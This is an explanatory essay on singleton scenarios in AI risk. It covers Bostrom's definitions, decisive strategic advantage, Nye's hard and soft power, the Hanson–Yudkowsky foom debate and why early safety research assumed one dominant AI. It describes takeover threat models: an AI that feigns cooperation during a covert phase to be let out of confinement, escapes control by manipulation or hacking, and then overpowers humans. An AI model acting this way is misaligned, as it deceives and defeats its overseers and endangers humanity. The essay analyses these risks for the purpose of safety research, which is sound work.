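# Singleton scenarios in AI risk: how one agent could come to hold decisive power, and why early AI safety research focused on it

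## What a singleton is, and what hard and soft power mean

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term to compare possible futures of humanity, and the most familiar example is a world government. Writers on AI risk are usually concerned with another case, in which one AI system, or the group that controls it, gains such an advantage that no state, company or rival system can resist it. Early AI safety research mostly treated some version of that case as the default.

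Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom also gives a looser definition, which requires only superiority across "many very general cognitive domains", and concedes that it is vague. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks criticized that vagueness in a 2019 lecture at Gresham College. Bostrom lists speed among the attributes of superintelligence, and Wilks objected that speed alone cannot be enough, since very fast arithmetical calculators have existed for decades.

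Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or humanity intend. It matters a great deal if one system becomes supreme, because that system's goals then determine what happens to everyone else. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay that contrasts a future with one dominant AI and a future with many, points out that if the team that builds the singleton fails to align it, it does not help that the runner-up could have aligned theirs.

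### Bostrom's definition

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. The fullest statement of the political sense is Bostrom's short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which writes up informal remarks he had published in 2002. The note appeared in a journal in 2006. Bostrom says the top-level agency would be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It would also be able to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

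Both are abilities, and an agency can hold an ability without using it much. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. A singleton can also contain many independent agents who pursue their own goals, as citizens do in a liberal democracy, and those agents or their representatives might decide what the singleton does. An agency is therefore a singleton if no one could successfully defy it on the matters it chose to control.

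Whether an agency is a singleton also depends on which other agencies can affect it. Bostrom does not count a world government on Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations could threaten it or frustrate its plans. A self-governing settlement on Mars with ships that could travel to Earth, for example, would be a second agency at the top level. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once, however, if they were so far apart that none could affect another.

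His first examples, a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, are familiar institutions on a larger scale. A friendly superintelligent machine would also qualify if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. But a singleton need not be friendly. *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, notes that a singleton might obliterate the civilization it came to rule.

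Two further examples have no ruler. In the first, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom counts those values together with everyone who holds them as an "agency" in a broad sense. This stretches the word quite far. The shared values also have to favour the same outcomes, a condition Bostrom leaves implicit. For example, two nations that each care only about their own survival have formally identical values but could still go to war over a river.

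In the second, a moral code spreads worldwide. Its followers are required to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor and enforce compliance easily enough, anyone still outside does better by joining. If the code is also prescriptive enough to coordinate action globally, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

In Bostrom's account, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that every party would prefer to avoid. This is why he treats world government as only one of many types of singleton. An EA Forum encyclopedia entry describes the requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent. Some later authors use the word more loosely. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), published in a military journal, applies it to a future AI that takes over central decision-making for "entire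 organizations and even societies". An AI that ran one army would fit that description but would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because other armies would remain.

The definition doesn't require great ability either. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's summary of the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book for an online reading group, explains his "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities passes this threshold if a patient, careful and internally coordinated agent with those capabilities and no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. Bostrom thinks the threshold is low enough that present human intelligence passes it, though on this view humanity lacks the necessary coordination.

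### Being ahead is not the same as being supreme

Bostrom's book adds a second term, decisive strategic advantage. He defines it, as *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes him, as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". This advantage would put its holder in a position to form a singleton. It is not itself a singleton, and discussions of AI risk often run together four conditions that can come apart:

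- An actor is ahead when its technology is better than anyone else's.
- It has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead and other resources would suffice for world domination if it tried.
- It uses the advantage when it acts to subdue or disable its rivals.
- It is a singleton when it has succeeded and can prevent new challengers from arising.

In 1945, for example, the United States was ahead because no other country had atomic bombs, but it is much less clear whether it had a decisive strategic advantage. Participants debated this in the comments on Katja Grace's (2014) *Superintelligence 7*, an earlier post for the same reading group. One suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its few weapons and built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that losing a few more cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had good air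 defences and had recently recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, any small group within it would have found that hard. These are informal comments, and their claims can't be tested.

America's nuclear lead was real, but it did not produce a singleton. American hawks advocated a preventive war in the years that followed. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an actor could gain such an advantage through AI, recounts that Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll, and Soviet bombers and missiles then ended that opportunity. Washington also tried a more consensual route, proposing to hand nuclear technology to an international agency. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw how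 easily the American-aligned West could outvote him.

The same essay argues that a decisive advantage requires both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing one's own development. An option that an actor would never take, even in retaliation, "can hardly count" as a decisive advantage under this definition. Whether a weapon gives a decisive advantage therefore depends on who holds it. In the essay's example, a terrorist group might be willing to use a pathogen that kills 99% of people and spares a chosen few, but a democracy would not.

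This is a sensible way to forecast what a particular government might do. It works less well for AI, where one of the main points in dispute is whether a system that could take over would choose to do so. A definition should not settle that in advance. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), which disputes that a single AI must come to dominate, separately examines whether a front-runner would gain the advantage and whether the holder would use it to form a singleton. Bostrom's broader definition fits that approach better.

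Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may require much more than destruction, since a dominant actor may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. For example, an AI that wiped out humanity but perished in the same attack would not have achieved domination.

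In a unipolar world one power dominates, and in a multipolar world several powers can check one another. *Scenarios and branch points* describes a multipolar scenario in which AI systems stop improving before any of them gains a decisive advantage, perhaps because of an international treaty, though a singleton might still emerge later. Whether a world is unipolar does not determine whether it is dangerous. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines the central risk as the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, whether by one AI system or many.

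### Hard and soft power

The definitions so far leave open what kind of power a singleton would have. International relations distinguishes hard power from soft power, a concept the political scientist Joseph Nye first published in 1990 (Nye 2021, *Soft power*). Nye's *Soft Power and Higher Education* defines soft power as the ability to get what you want through attraction rather than coercion or payments. Hard power works through coercion or payments. In Nye's favourite illustration, a robber who holds a gun to your head uses hard power and gets your wallet whatever you think, while someone using soft power has to persuade you to give it up freely, which depends entirely on what you think.

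Nye's category of hard power includes sanctions, payments and bribes as well as armies. A bribe counts because it changes what people do without changing what they want. A company that controlled the world's supply of some essential good and could sell or withhold it would have hard power even if it owned no weapons.

Nye treats the difference between hard and soft power as one of degree. His spectrum runs from coercion through economic inducement and agenda-setting to attraction. He calls the first two "command" power and the last two "co-optive" power. Agenda-setting means controlling which options a society discusses, which can make others drop a preference because it seems unrealistic. Nye counts this as soft power even though it doesn't rely on attraction.

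Nye also compares world politics to chess on three boards. When he wrote, the United States was the only superpower on the military board. On the economic board, it could not get its way on trade or antitrust without Europe, Japan, China and others. On the board of transnational issues, such as terrorism and disease, power was widely scattered. A country can therefore be the only superpower in one domain and still be far from a singleton, which would need the final say in every domain from which a challenge could come.

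Nye's distinction between hard and soft power is a good way to sort the powers a would-be singleton would need, because force, wealth and persuasion call for different defences. Bostrom's note does not use these terms, and the distinction is not established in the literature on AI singletons.

### Is covert manipulation soft power?

Much of the concern about AI and politics involves fake accounts, invented news and deception tailored to the individual. Nye does not count these as soft power, although they work on the mind. In *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, he classes them as a type of hard power called "sharp power", a term the analysts Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig coined for the information warfare of authoritarian states. He argues that soft power rests on voluntarism, meaning that the target is free to choose. All persuasion involves some framing, but framing that shades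 into deception limits that choice and becomes a form of coercion. China's state news agency is therefore using soft power when it broadcasts openly abroad, while a Chinese state broadcaster that secretly backs foreign radio stations is using sharp power. In his 2018 Taipei Times column, Nye is a little more cautious, writing that extreme deception "can be viewed as coercive", though it is not violent.

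Others divide power differently. In *Forget Hearts and Minds*, Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig (2018) describe the manipulation of culture, education and media as a third type of power, alongside hard and soft. By contrast, a critic mentioned in Duck of Minerva's *What's the Matter with Soft Power?* argues that a government that gives up manipulation is engaged in "mere dialogue" and is not exercising soft power. The reply in the same text is that this underestimates pull as opposed to push, and that manipulation, once people notice it, destroys the credibility that soft power depends on.

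Nye's classification seems the most useful for AI because it points to a remedy. Exposure works against deception, though it does little against an actor whom people openly admire. But Nye asks both whether the influence is open and whether the target remains free to choose. A superintelligence could tell only the truth, under its own name, and still be so persuasive that almost nobody could resist. Its influence would be open, but it is not obvious that its targets would remain free to choose.

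### The six superpowers

Bostrom's book names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. He calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, so beating the best human expert is not enough. The uses in the table below come from Grace's summary, and the right-hand column applies Nye's terms, hard and soft power, to them.

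| Superpower | What it is for | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence | Mixed: it can supply the other five |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Mixed: it directs force and persuasion alike |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, gaining support, encouraging desired actions | Soft where it is open, hard where it deceives |
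| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Hard |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Hard |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on a takeover | Hard, since payment is inducement |

Most of the list is hard power, and the one entry that could be soft is labelled as a form of manipulation. This sorting is rough, because hacking can also support a campaign of influence, as when Russian intelligence broke into the Democratic National Committee's emails and generated weeks of American news coverage. Wealth can attract people as well as pay them, and Nye counts admiration for a country's prosperity as a source of soft power.

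The list also depends on the assumption that cognitive ability leads to power over the world. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned this in a review of the book that Grace quotes. Bostrom points out that humans gained enormous power after a small increase in brain size over other apes. Davis answered that an earlier, much larger increase had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligent computer may be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. Neither analogy settles the question, but Davis's shows that each row of the table needs its own argument for how cognitive ability would lead to control.

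Nye's terms can describe singletons as well as abilities. A singleton that took power by conquest would rely mostly on hard power. In the takeover scenario in Bostrom's book, an AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and finally carries out its plan in the open, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. After that it would not need anyone's approval. The AI does use persuasion in the second stage, but that persuasion is deceptive, so on Nye's account it is also hard power.

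The moral-code singleton would rest mostly on soft power. Its first followers adopt the code because they accept it, and the order lasts only as long as most people still accept it, since the followers enforce it themselves. But preferential treatment for members is an inducement and enforcement is coercion, so the last agents to join may do so for reasons that Nye would classify as hard power. Bostrom's case of converged values involves even less compulsion, and if the cultures reached the same values independently, nobody exercised power over anybody. A world republic would fall somewhere between soft and hard power, because its laws would rest on consent but police would enforce its taxes.

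### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom also proposes the singleton hypothesis, which holds that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. The hypothesis sets no date, does not require AI, and leaves open whether the result would be good or bad.

Bostrom starts from history. Humans have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to multinational organizations and regional alliances. If the trend continues, it ends with a single political unit. This argument is suggestive but not strong. Today's bodies above the nation state lack the powers in Bostrom's definition. The last step also differs from the earlier ones, because smaller societies often merged under pressure from outside rivals, and a world uniting under one government would have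 none.

His next reason is technology. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI could all make a singleton easier to create and hold together. He concedes that cryptography makes this harder, at least for singletons that depend on strong central control.

Support for a singleton could also build gradually if only a singleton can solve certain global problems and those problems become more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war. He adds that enlightened resistance might reduce the chances of a singleton forming if its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

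The hypothesis is that a singleton will eventually form, so a thousand years without one would not refute it. Bostrom thinks a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. If that is right, and a world of many powers has no comparable way to make itself permanent, a singleton would need to form only once, at any time, for the hypothesis to be true. Space settlement complicates this, because once independent colonies were established within reach of Earth, unifying the planet would no longer be enough to create a singleton.

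Bostrom's remaining reason is that a single agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom. It could then use that lead to prevent others from catching up, above all in the technologies its own security depended on. A singleton could form this way without a long trend or anyone's consent. Early AI safety researchers worried about this route most.

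## Why early AI safety research assumed one dominant system

The idea that one technical breakthrough could give one group control of the world is older than AI safety research. Bostrom cites Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a 1980s book about nanotechnology, for the idea of a decisive technological lead. Nanotechnological machines might build copies of themselves, so whoever had them first could multiply them very quickly.

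Between about 1998 and 2014, a small group of writers applied similar reasoning to AI. Besides Bostrom, the most influential was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was about how to design a self-improving AI whose goals would stay benevolent as it rewrote itself. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, Bostrom included the danger that people might give the first superintelligence the wrong goals by mistake. His emphasis on the first system makes sense only if later systems come too late to change the outcome.

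### The chain of reasoning

Pieced together from the texts of this period, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system becomes able to improve itself, and its abilities then grow very quickly. Writers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.
2. One project is ahead of all the others when the explosion starts.
3. That project's lead becomes decisive, because its system improves faster than anyone else can copy it or catch up.
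4. The system, or the group that controls it, uses the advantage to take control of the world.
5. Its control is permanent.
6. Therefore the goals of one system settle the future.

Any of the premises could be false even if the ones before it are true. For example, AI might improve very quickly while everyone shares the improvements. Someone could find every premise likely and still think the conclusion is probably false. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

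In a 2008 book chapter on AI as a factor in global risk, Yudkowsky described what would have to be true for a single project to make the world safe by itself. The first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement would have to be able to wipe out humanity if it were unfriendly, and to stop any later hostile AI if it were friendly. If both conditions hold, the outcome depends on whether that first AI is friendly.

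Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would use its advantage because it would gain more by taking over than by trading. The argument appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts that he and the economist Robin Hanson wrote mostly in 2008. Suppose an AI has a decisive lead and goals unrelated to human welfare. If sharing its technology and trading is worth 10 units to it and taking over the universe is worth 1,000, it will take over. It should try even with a 2% chance of success, if failure would leave it with nothing. But Yudkowsky made up these numbers for illustration, and an AI with a lot to lose from failure, or little to gain from more resources, might choose differently.

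Control would be permanent only if no rival ever displaced the system and the system's own goals never drifted. Yudkowsky thought a badly designed AI's values might well change during its early, haphazard attempts to improve itself. He thought it would eventually be able to alter itself without any risk to its goals, and would then keep whatever goals it had by then.

### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom divides the takeover scenario in *Superintelligence* into four phases.

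In the pre-criticality phase, human programmers build a "seed AI", a system that can help improve itself. It relies on them at first but gradually does more of the development itself. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the system becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Its improvements then help it improve faster, and it acquires the rest of Bostrom's six superpowers.

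In the covert preparation phase that follows, if the AI's makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it may persuade them to let it out by pretending to cooperate. The overt implementation phase begins once the AI is strong enough that secrecy no longer matters.

The phases describe a contest between one AI and humanity, with no second AI of similar ability. Bostrom treats the size of the front-runner's lead as a separate question, in an earlier chapter. The absence of a rival matters because a rival could interfere at several points. During the covert phase, for instance, it might notice preparations that human overseers had missed.

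The covert phase also makes safety testing less reliable. Good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong, because a system with bad goals would also have a reason to behave well while it is weak. Hanson included this concern in his 2008 summary of Yudkowsky's position.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The closest examination of the premises about the lead came several years before Bostrom's book. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". MIRI later published the exchange as a free 730-page ebook. Haggstrom (2013), in a summary written when the ebook appeared, described the scenario as a spiral of self-improvement that produces, within weeks or even hours, an AI capable of taking over the world.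 The LessWrong page on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists two sequels, a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and a 2014 post by Hanson.

Hanson expected AI to bring a major change, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies and each invention became a starting point for others. He thought the most likely cause would be brain emulation, the copying of particular human minds into computers (he called the copies "ems"). From past trends, he estimated that the world economy might begin to grow 100 to 1,000 times faster than today sometime in the next century. Yudkowsky also expected a drastic acceleration, but the two disagreed about whether it would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

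Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that improve its other tools and keeps the improvements to itself. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He then gave a real case that he thought came close. By 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not take over anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

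Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He borrowed the number k from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes; here it is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. The process dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k stays above 1. Better computers helped Engelbart's team build better computers, but the team's brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky doubted that the team could have kept k above 1 even if it had made its own chips and generated its own electricity.

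Eliezer Yudkowsky thought an AI that could rewrite its own design would be different from anything in history. Natural selection produced ever more complex organisms while selection itself hardly changed. Human brains then produced science and industry, but the design of the brain stayed the same. A self-improving AI would get better at improving itself with each improvement it made.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a bond. If an investor holds a bond and never reinvests the interest, the total interest grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the investor uses the interest to buy more bonds, then dy/dt = my, and the holding grows exponentially. His model for a civilization that runs on its own computers went further. Computing power has historically grown exponentially, roughly as y = eᵗ, with human researchers working at a constant speed. The growth rate is then eᵗ as well. If faster computers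 also make the researchers faster, he suggested replacing the t in that growth rate with y, which gives

dy/dt = eʸ, with the solution y = −ln(C − t).

In this equation, computing power becomes infinite at time C. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen literally, because physics limits computing hardware. He claimed that loops of this type tend either to die out or to keep accelerating. He considered steady, moderate growth unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength.

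Hanson did not find the mathematics convincing. In any economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with only rare jumps to a faster rate. A modeller who picks two such factors and leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns, can easily produce equations in which growth accelerates to infinity. Hanson also thought history was evidence against the theory. Yudkowsky's account seemed to imply that the appearance of human culture was a far bigger change than farming or industry, but the three increases in growth rate look similar in size. Hanson's third objection was that being able to rewrite its own design does not give a system the knowledge of what to change.

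This part of the debate was inconclusive because a differential equation only expresses an assumption about how strong the feedback is, and neither man had measured that strength.

Hanson wrote that the main disagreement was over "locality", or whether improvements stay within one project or spread to its rivals. If AI projects learn from one another, the whole field may advance quickly without any single project getting far ahead.

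Yudkowsky thought AI systems would find it very hard to share what they had learned. In 2008, researchers building a new AI program could sometimes import raw data, but almost never the knowledge another program had learned. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple when they first see one, their thoughts about apples are in effect written in different languages. This is a problem even if both run the same code, and a much worse one if their designs differ. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI to find it far easier to improve itself than to sell its improvements to another AI, so the compounding gains would stay with the AI that made them.

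Hanson replied that this described academic research, where people have little incentive to make their systems compatible. New technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles (some early cars ran on steam) and then converge on standards. Commercial developers have strong reasons to share standards and reuse one another's work, and developers who start from scratch rarely beat those who do. His 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* had argued more broadly that futurists often imagine self-sufficient groups, such as independent space colonies, because people underestimate how much they depend on a worldwide division of labour. An isolated group may be more capable than it used to be, but connected groups have improved too and are still far ahead.

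Yudkowsky pointed out that systems do not always come to rely on connections with other systems. A typical computer does its difficult calculations on its own processors instead of sending them to distant specialized systems, although sending information costs almost nothing.

Hanson then separated an AI's "architecture", meaning its most important and least modular features, from its "content", meaning its many small, modular features, such as particular pieces of knowledge. Content is easy to share and builds up gradually. One project could race ahead only if architecture mattered most and powerful architectural insights came in quick succession. Yudkowsky believed that intelligence was mostly architecture, and that architecture was mostly a matter of deep insights.

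Hanson tried to estimate how many insights a system would need to take over the world. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective (2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000), which he thought was nowhere near enough. There are nearly 10¹⁰ people, so he reckoned it would need to be about ten billion times as capable as one person, or about 33 doublings. This test is probably too strict, since small groups have conquered much larger populations without out-producing them.

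Yudkowsky replied that people waste so much effort on false leads and bad ideas that correcting the known flaws of human thinking would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that someone can see a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

Yudkowsky's post *Total Nano Domination* describes an international race to create ems (brain emulations) in which one state gets working em researchers a day before its rivals. If nanotechnology has already made computers extremely powerful, these ems might run at 10,000 times human speed and do more than a year of work in an hour. They could use that year of work to reach 100,000 times human speed and then do more than ten years of work in the next hour, so a one-day lead could amount to many years of research.

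He acknowledged that the states could stay level by sharing everything, but each would have to trust the others not to hold back a useful trick. He said he did not expect this particular future, and told the story to show that races become less stable as more of the research and production happens inside one system.

The scenario depends on computing power becoming cheap before anyone knows how to use it for thinking. Yudkowsky agreed that if the first ems ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would give their owner no special advantage. Hanson similarly argued that if the scanning technology came first, while computers were still expensive, ems would displace human workers gradually as costs fell. A sudden winner was more likely if the last breakthrough came when running an em already cost far less than a human wage.

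Hanson found the speed of AI progress the hardest part of Yudkowsky's scenario to believe. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that an AI might go from much stupider than a human to much smarter in under a week, leaving rival teams no time to react. Yudkowsky replied that a week only sounds short to humans, since a 2 GHz processor can perform about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in that time. He added that his argument would still hold if the process took two years. Hanson said that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

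The processor comparison looks weaker now. Beren Millidge notes in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that the classic theory assumed an AGI could think at roughly the clock speed of a processor. Current systems produce at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) per second, because each step of thought takes a huge number of processor operations. This lowers the speed in the comparison by a factor of about a million, but it doesn't affect the version of the argument that takes two years.

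Hanson worried that expecting a single winner could itself lead groups to fight for total victory. If a group believes that its rivals want total victory, it will refuse to share technology and put everything into winning, and its rivals may feel forced to do the same. He called this a "total tech war" and thought people could see almost any large new technology that way if they expected others to. Announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world would look like an act of war, even if its makers claimed the AI would be benevolent.

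Yudkowsky objected to the label, since nobody in his account needed to fight anyone. He distinguished three ways a technology might develop:

- Progress may be so smooth that no one can dominate even if nobody shares.
- It may be steep enough that one participant pulls ahead if nobody shares, while sharing keeps everyone roughly level.
- It may contain sudden jumps, so that even after full sharing, one more discovery gives someone the option of taking over.

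Expectations could be self-fulfilling only if the outcome depended on whether competitors shared, which he thought was probably true of nanotechnology. He placed AI among the technologies that advance in sudden jumps, where one competitor could become dominant whatever people believed beforehand. Hanson said he had not yet seen the argument for putting AI in that group. This framing is useful because it separates what the technology allows from what competitors choose to do.

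Yudkowsky also argued that people might not be protected even if AI systems advanced together and traded with one another, because they could do so without humans. No one could install the improvements in a biological brain, and fast AIs would have little reason to wait for slow human partners. They might then agree among themselves to cut people out. Hanson thought this underestimated institutions. He argued that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace with one another, and would find it hard to exterminate one group of owners without endangering the protection the rest relied on.

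His reply depends on AIs being unable to tell a safe exception from a dangerous precedent, but human societies have often taken property from one group while still protecting everyone else's. The fallback also changes the argument a great deal, because in it a similar catastrophe happens without anyone gaining a decisive lead.

Later developments do not clearly favour either man. Large language models learn from human writing, which fits Hanson's view that an AI must inherit a great deal of content from human culture. Their developers have also copied many of one another's methods. But Yudkowsky looks closer to the truth in arguing that human-level skill in one difficult field would probably require a mind capable of learning many others. A single model can write software and answer medical questions, whereas Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect a large population of specialists, none more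 capable overall than a person.

### What the assumption did to research

If one system's goals will permanently determine the future, researchers have to get those goals right the first time. Millidge calls alignment in such a world "single shot". If many AIs share power, people could learn from a flawed system and improve the next one.

This helps to explain why MIRI set such a high standard of proof. Yudkowsky wrote that testing could not guarantee that an AI had the intended values and that a single mistake might be fatal. He wanted an AI that could modify itself a billion times in a row, with a guarantee at every step that its goals would stay the same. He would have had no reason to ask for this guarantee if he had expected engineers to correct the AI after its release.

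The assumption also made the choice of the system's goals enormously important. Yudkowsky insisted that programmers must not install their own ideals, whether libertarian or socialist, in a system whose values would apply to everyone. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want on fuller reflection, then act on the parts with the most coherent support. Hanson replied that the designers would still be making a choice for everyone, and that many people would see the attempt as an act of war. The dispute would hardly arise over one AI among thousands, since people who disliked its values could use another.

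Much of this work centred on one idealized agent with a definite goal and nearly unlimited ability to pursue it. Yudkowsky imagined such an agent when he compared trading with taking over, and when he warned that an AI with a randomly chosen goal might turn the galaxies into paperclips. In another post he asked what a person should do with unlimited power. He valued the question because such power removes every excuse based on necessity and shows what the person actually wants. But a powerful agent among equals would have real constraints, and most of its difficult decisions would be about them.

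Early researchers gave less attention to how multiple AIs would deal with one another. Hanson raised several questions about this in 2008, such as whether developers should have to carry insurance against harm their systems cause, and whether competing projects could reduce inequality by owning shares in one another. If one system is about to take over, the answers matter only for a short time. Millidge notes that wealth and ownership lose their ordinary meaning under a singleton, since people would keep their property only as long as the singleton let them. Researchers who expected a singleton therefore had little reason to study the economics of a world with many AIs.

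Hanson accepted that much of this reasoning followed from its premises. In a post summarizing Yudkowsky's view, he wrote that if no one can stop all other attempts to build such an AI, the strategy that seemed to follow was to try to build a friendly one first. He said he did not disagree with that step, but he doubted the earlier claims about speed and architecture. The research programme was a reasonable response to those premises, so critics had to start with them.

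### Other reasons for the focus

Besides believing the premises, researchers may have focused on a single system because one agent with one goal is much easier to analyse than a society of agents. Yudkowsky came close to acknowledging this when he compared his method with Hanson's. He complained that Hanson's models contained many "black boxes" that behaved like cheaper humans. He preferred to look inside the box, and said he did not spend much time thinking about more than one box at once. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves interactions between systems outside the method.

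Researchers' intellectual backgrounds probably mattered too. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's outlook was "distinctly economic". One commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Singletons Rule OK* suggested that economists expect competition to turn out well because the competitors they study are human, with families, reputations and moral feelings that restrain them. This is speculative, and one could equally say that people who study how to design minds tend to expect a better design to win.

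Some researchers may have planned for a singleton as a worst case, whether or not they expected one, much as engineers plan for the heaviest load a bridge might bear. On this view, precautions that work for an AI nobody can resist should also work for weaker ones. This could justify some of the work, but it does not describe Yudkowsky's reasoning, since he called a rapid rise by an unfriendly AI the "default case". A single supreme AI may also not be the worst case in every respect, because safeguards designed for one system may do nothing about harmful competition among many.

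The lack of advanced AI to examine must have contributed to the assumption of one dominant system. Both sides of the 2008 debate argued instead from chimpanzee brains, the spread of farming, a chess program, and Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Millidge argues that almost nobody predicted the nature of today's language models and that most earlier alignment research does not obviously apply to them. He thinks researchers in 2015, if asked to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors, would almost certainly have failed and would not have known where to begin. Techniques that worked fairly well came only after several years of trial and error.

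But Hanson had no advanced systems to study either, and he reached the opposite conclusion. The shortage of evidence explains why the argument was so abstract and lasted so long, but not why MIRI settled on a single system. The simplest explanation for that choice is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues found the premises convincing. A single agent was also easier to study, which then gave them less reason to revisit the question.

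### Dissent and alternatives

The single-system assumption was common among the small group of people who worked on the dangers of superintelligence, but Yudkowsky's view was never the consensus among people who worked on AI more broadly. Hanson observed in 2008 that most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky, and added that if they had agreed, governments would probably already be regulating AI as severely as nuclear weapons.

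Opinions varied even within that group. James Miller, an economist who contributed to the debate, suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different periods. Hanson was describing the world after the first ems, and Yudkowsky the world after an intelligence explosion. Both could be right if a long time separated those periods.

Carl Shulman, another contributor, thought that a world of ems might not stay competitive. In Hanson's scenario, human investors could keep their wealth only if ems were obedient enough. Shulman argued that a state could use such obedient ems to create a singleton by force. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology to a private firm. So a world that started out multipolar might still become a singleton, controlled by a government rather than an AI.

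A chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also considers a world in which no single system becomes dominant. Bostrom asks what would happen to wages if machines could do almost any job more cheaply than people, and compares human workers to horses after the arrival of the car. Digital workers could copy themselves cheaply, so their numbers might grow until each earned barely enough to keep running. He also discusses how a singleton might still form later, for example by treaty. The book is less one-sided than its reputation, but its account of takeover by a single AI had more influence than this chapter on how people pictured the danger.

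### How opinion shifted

In a footnote to his 2026 essay, Millidge observes that belief in a single dominant AI was most common in the earliest days of AI, and again when OpenAI was clearly several years ahead of its competitors. Now that many companies seem close, more people argue for a future with many AIs, or assume one. He thinks the timing of these shifts is probably not a coincidence.

The older view hasn't disappeared. Millidge points to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which the leading American company's AI either takes over the world or divides it with its Chinese rival. He also thinks the singleton hypothesis underlies much of the talk of an AI race between nations and some early investment in AI companies, since a prize the winner keeps forever would justify almost any expense.

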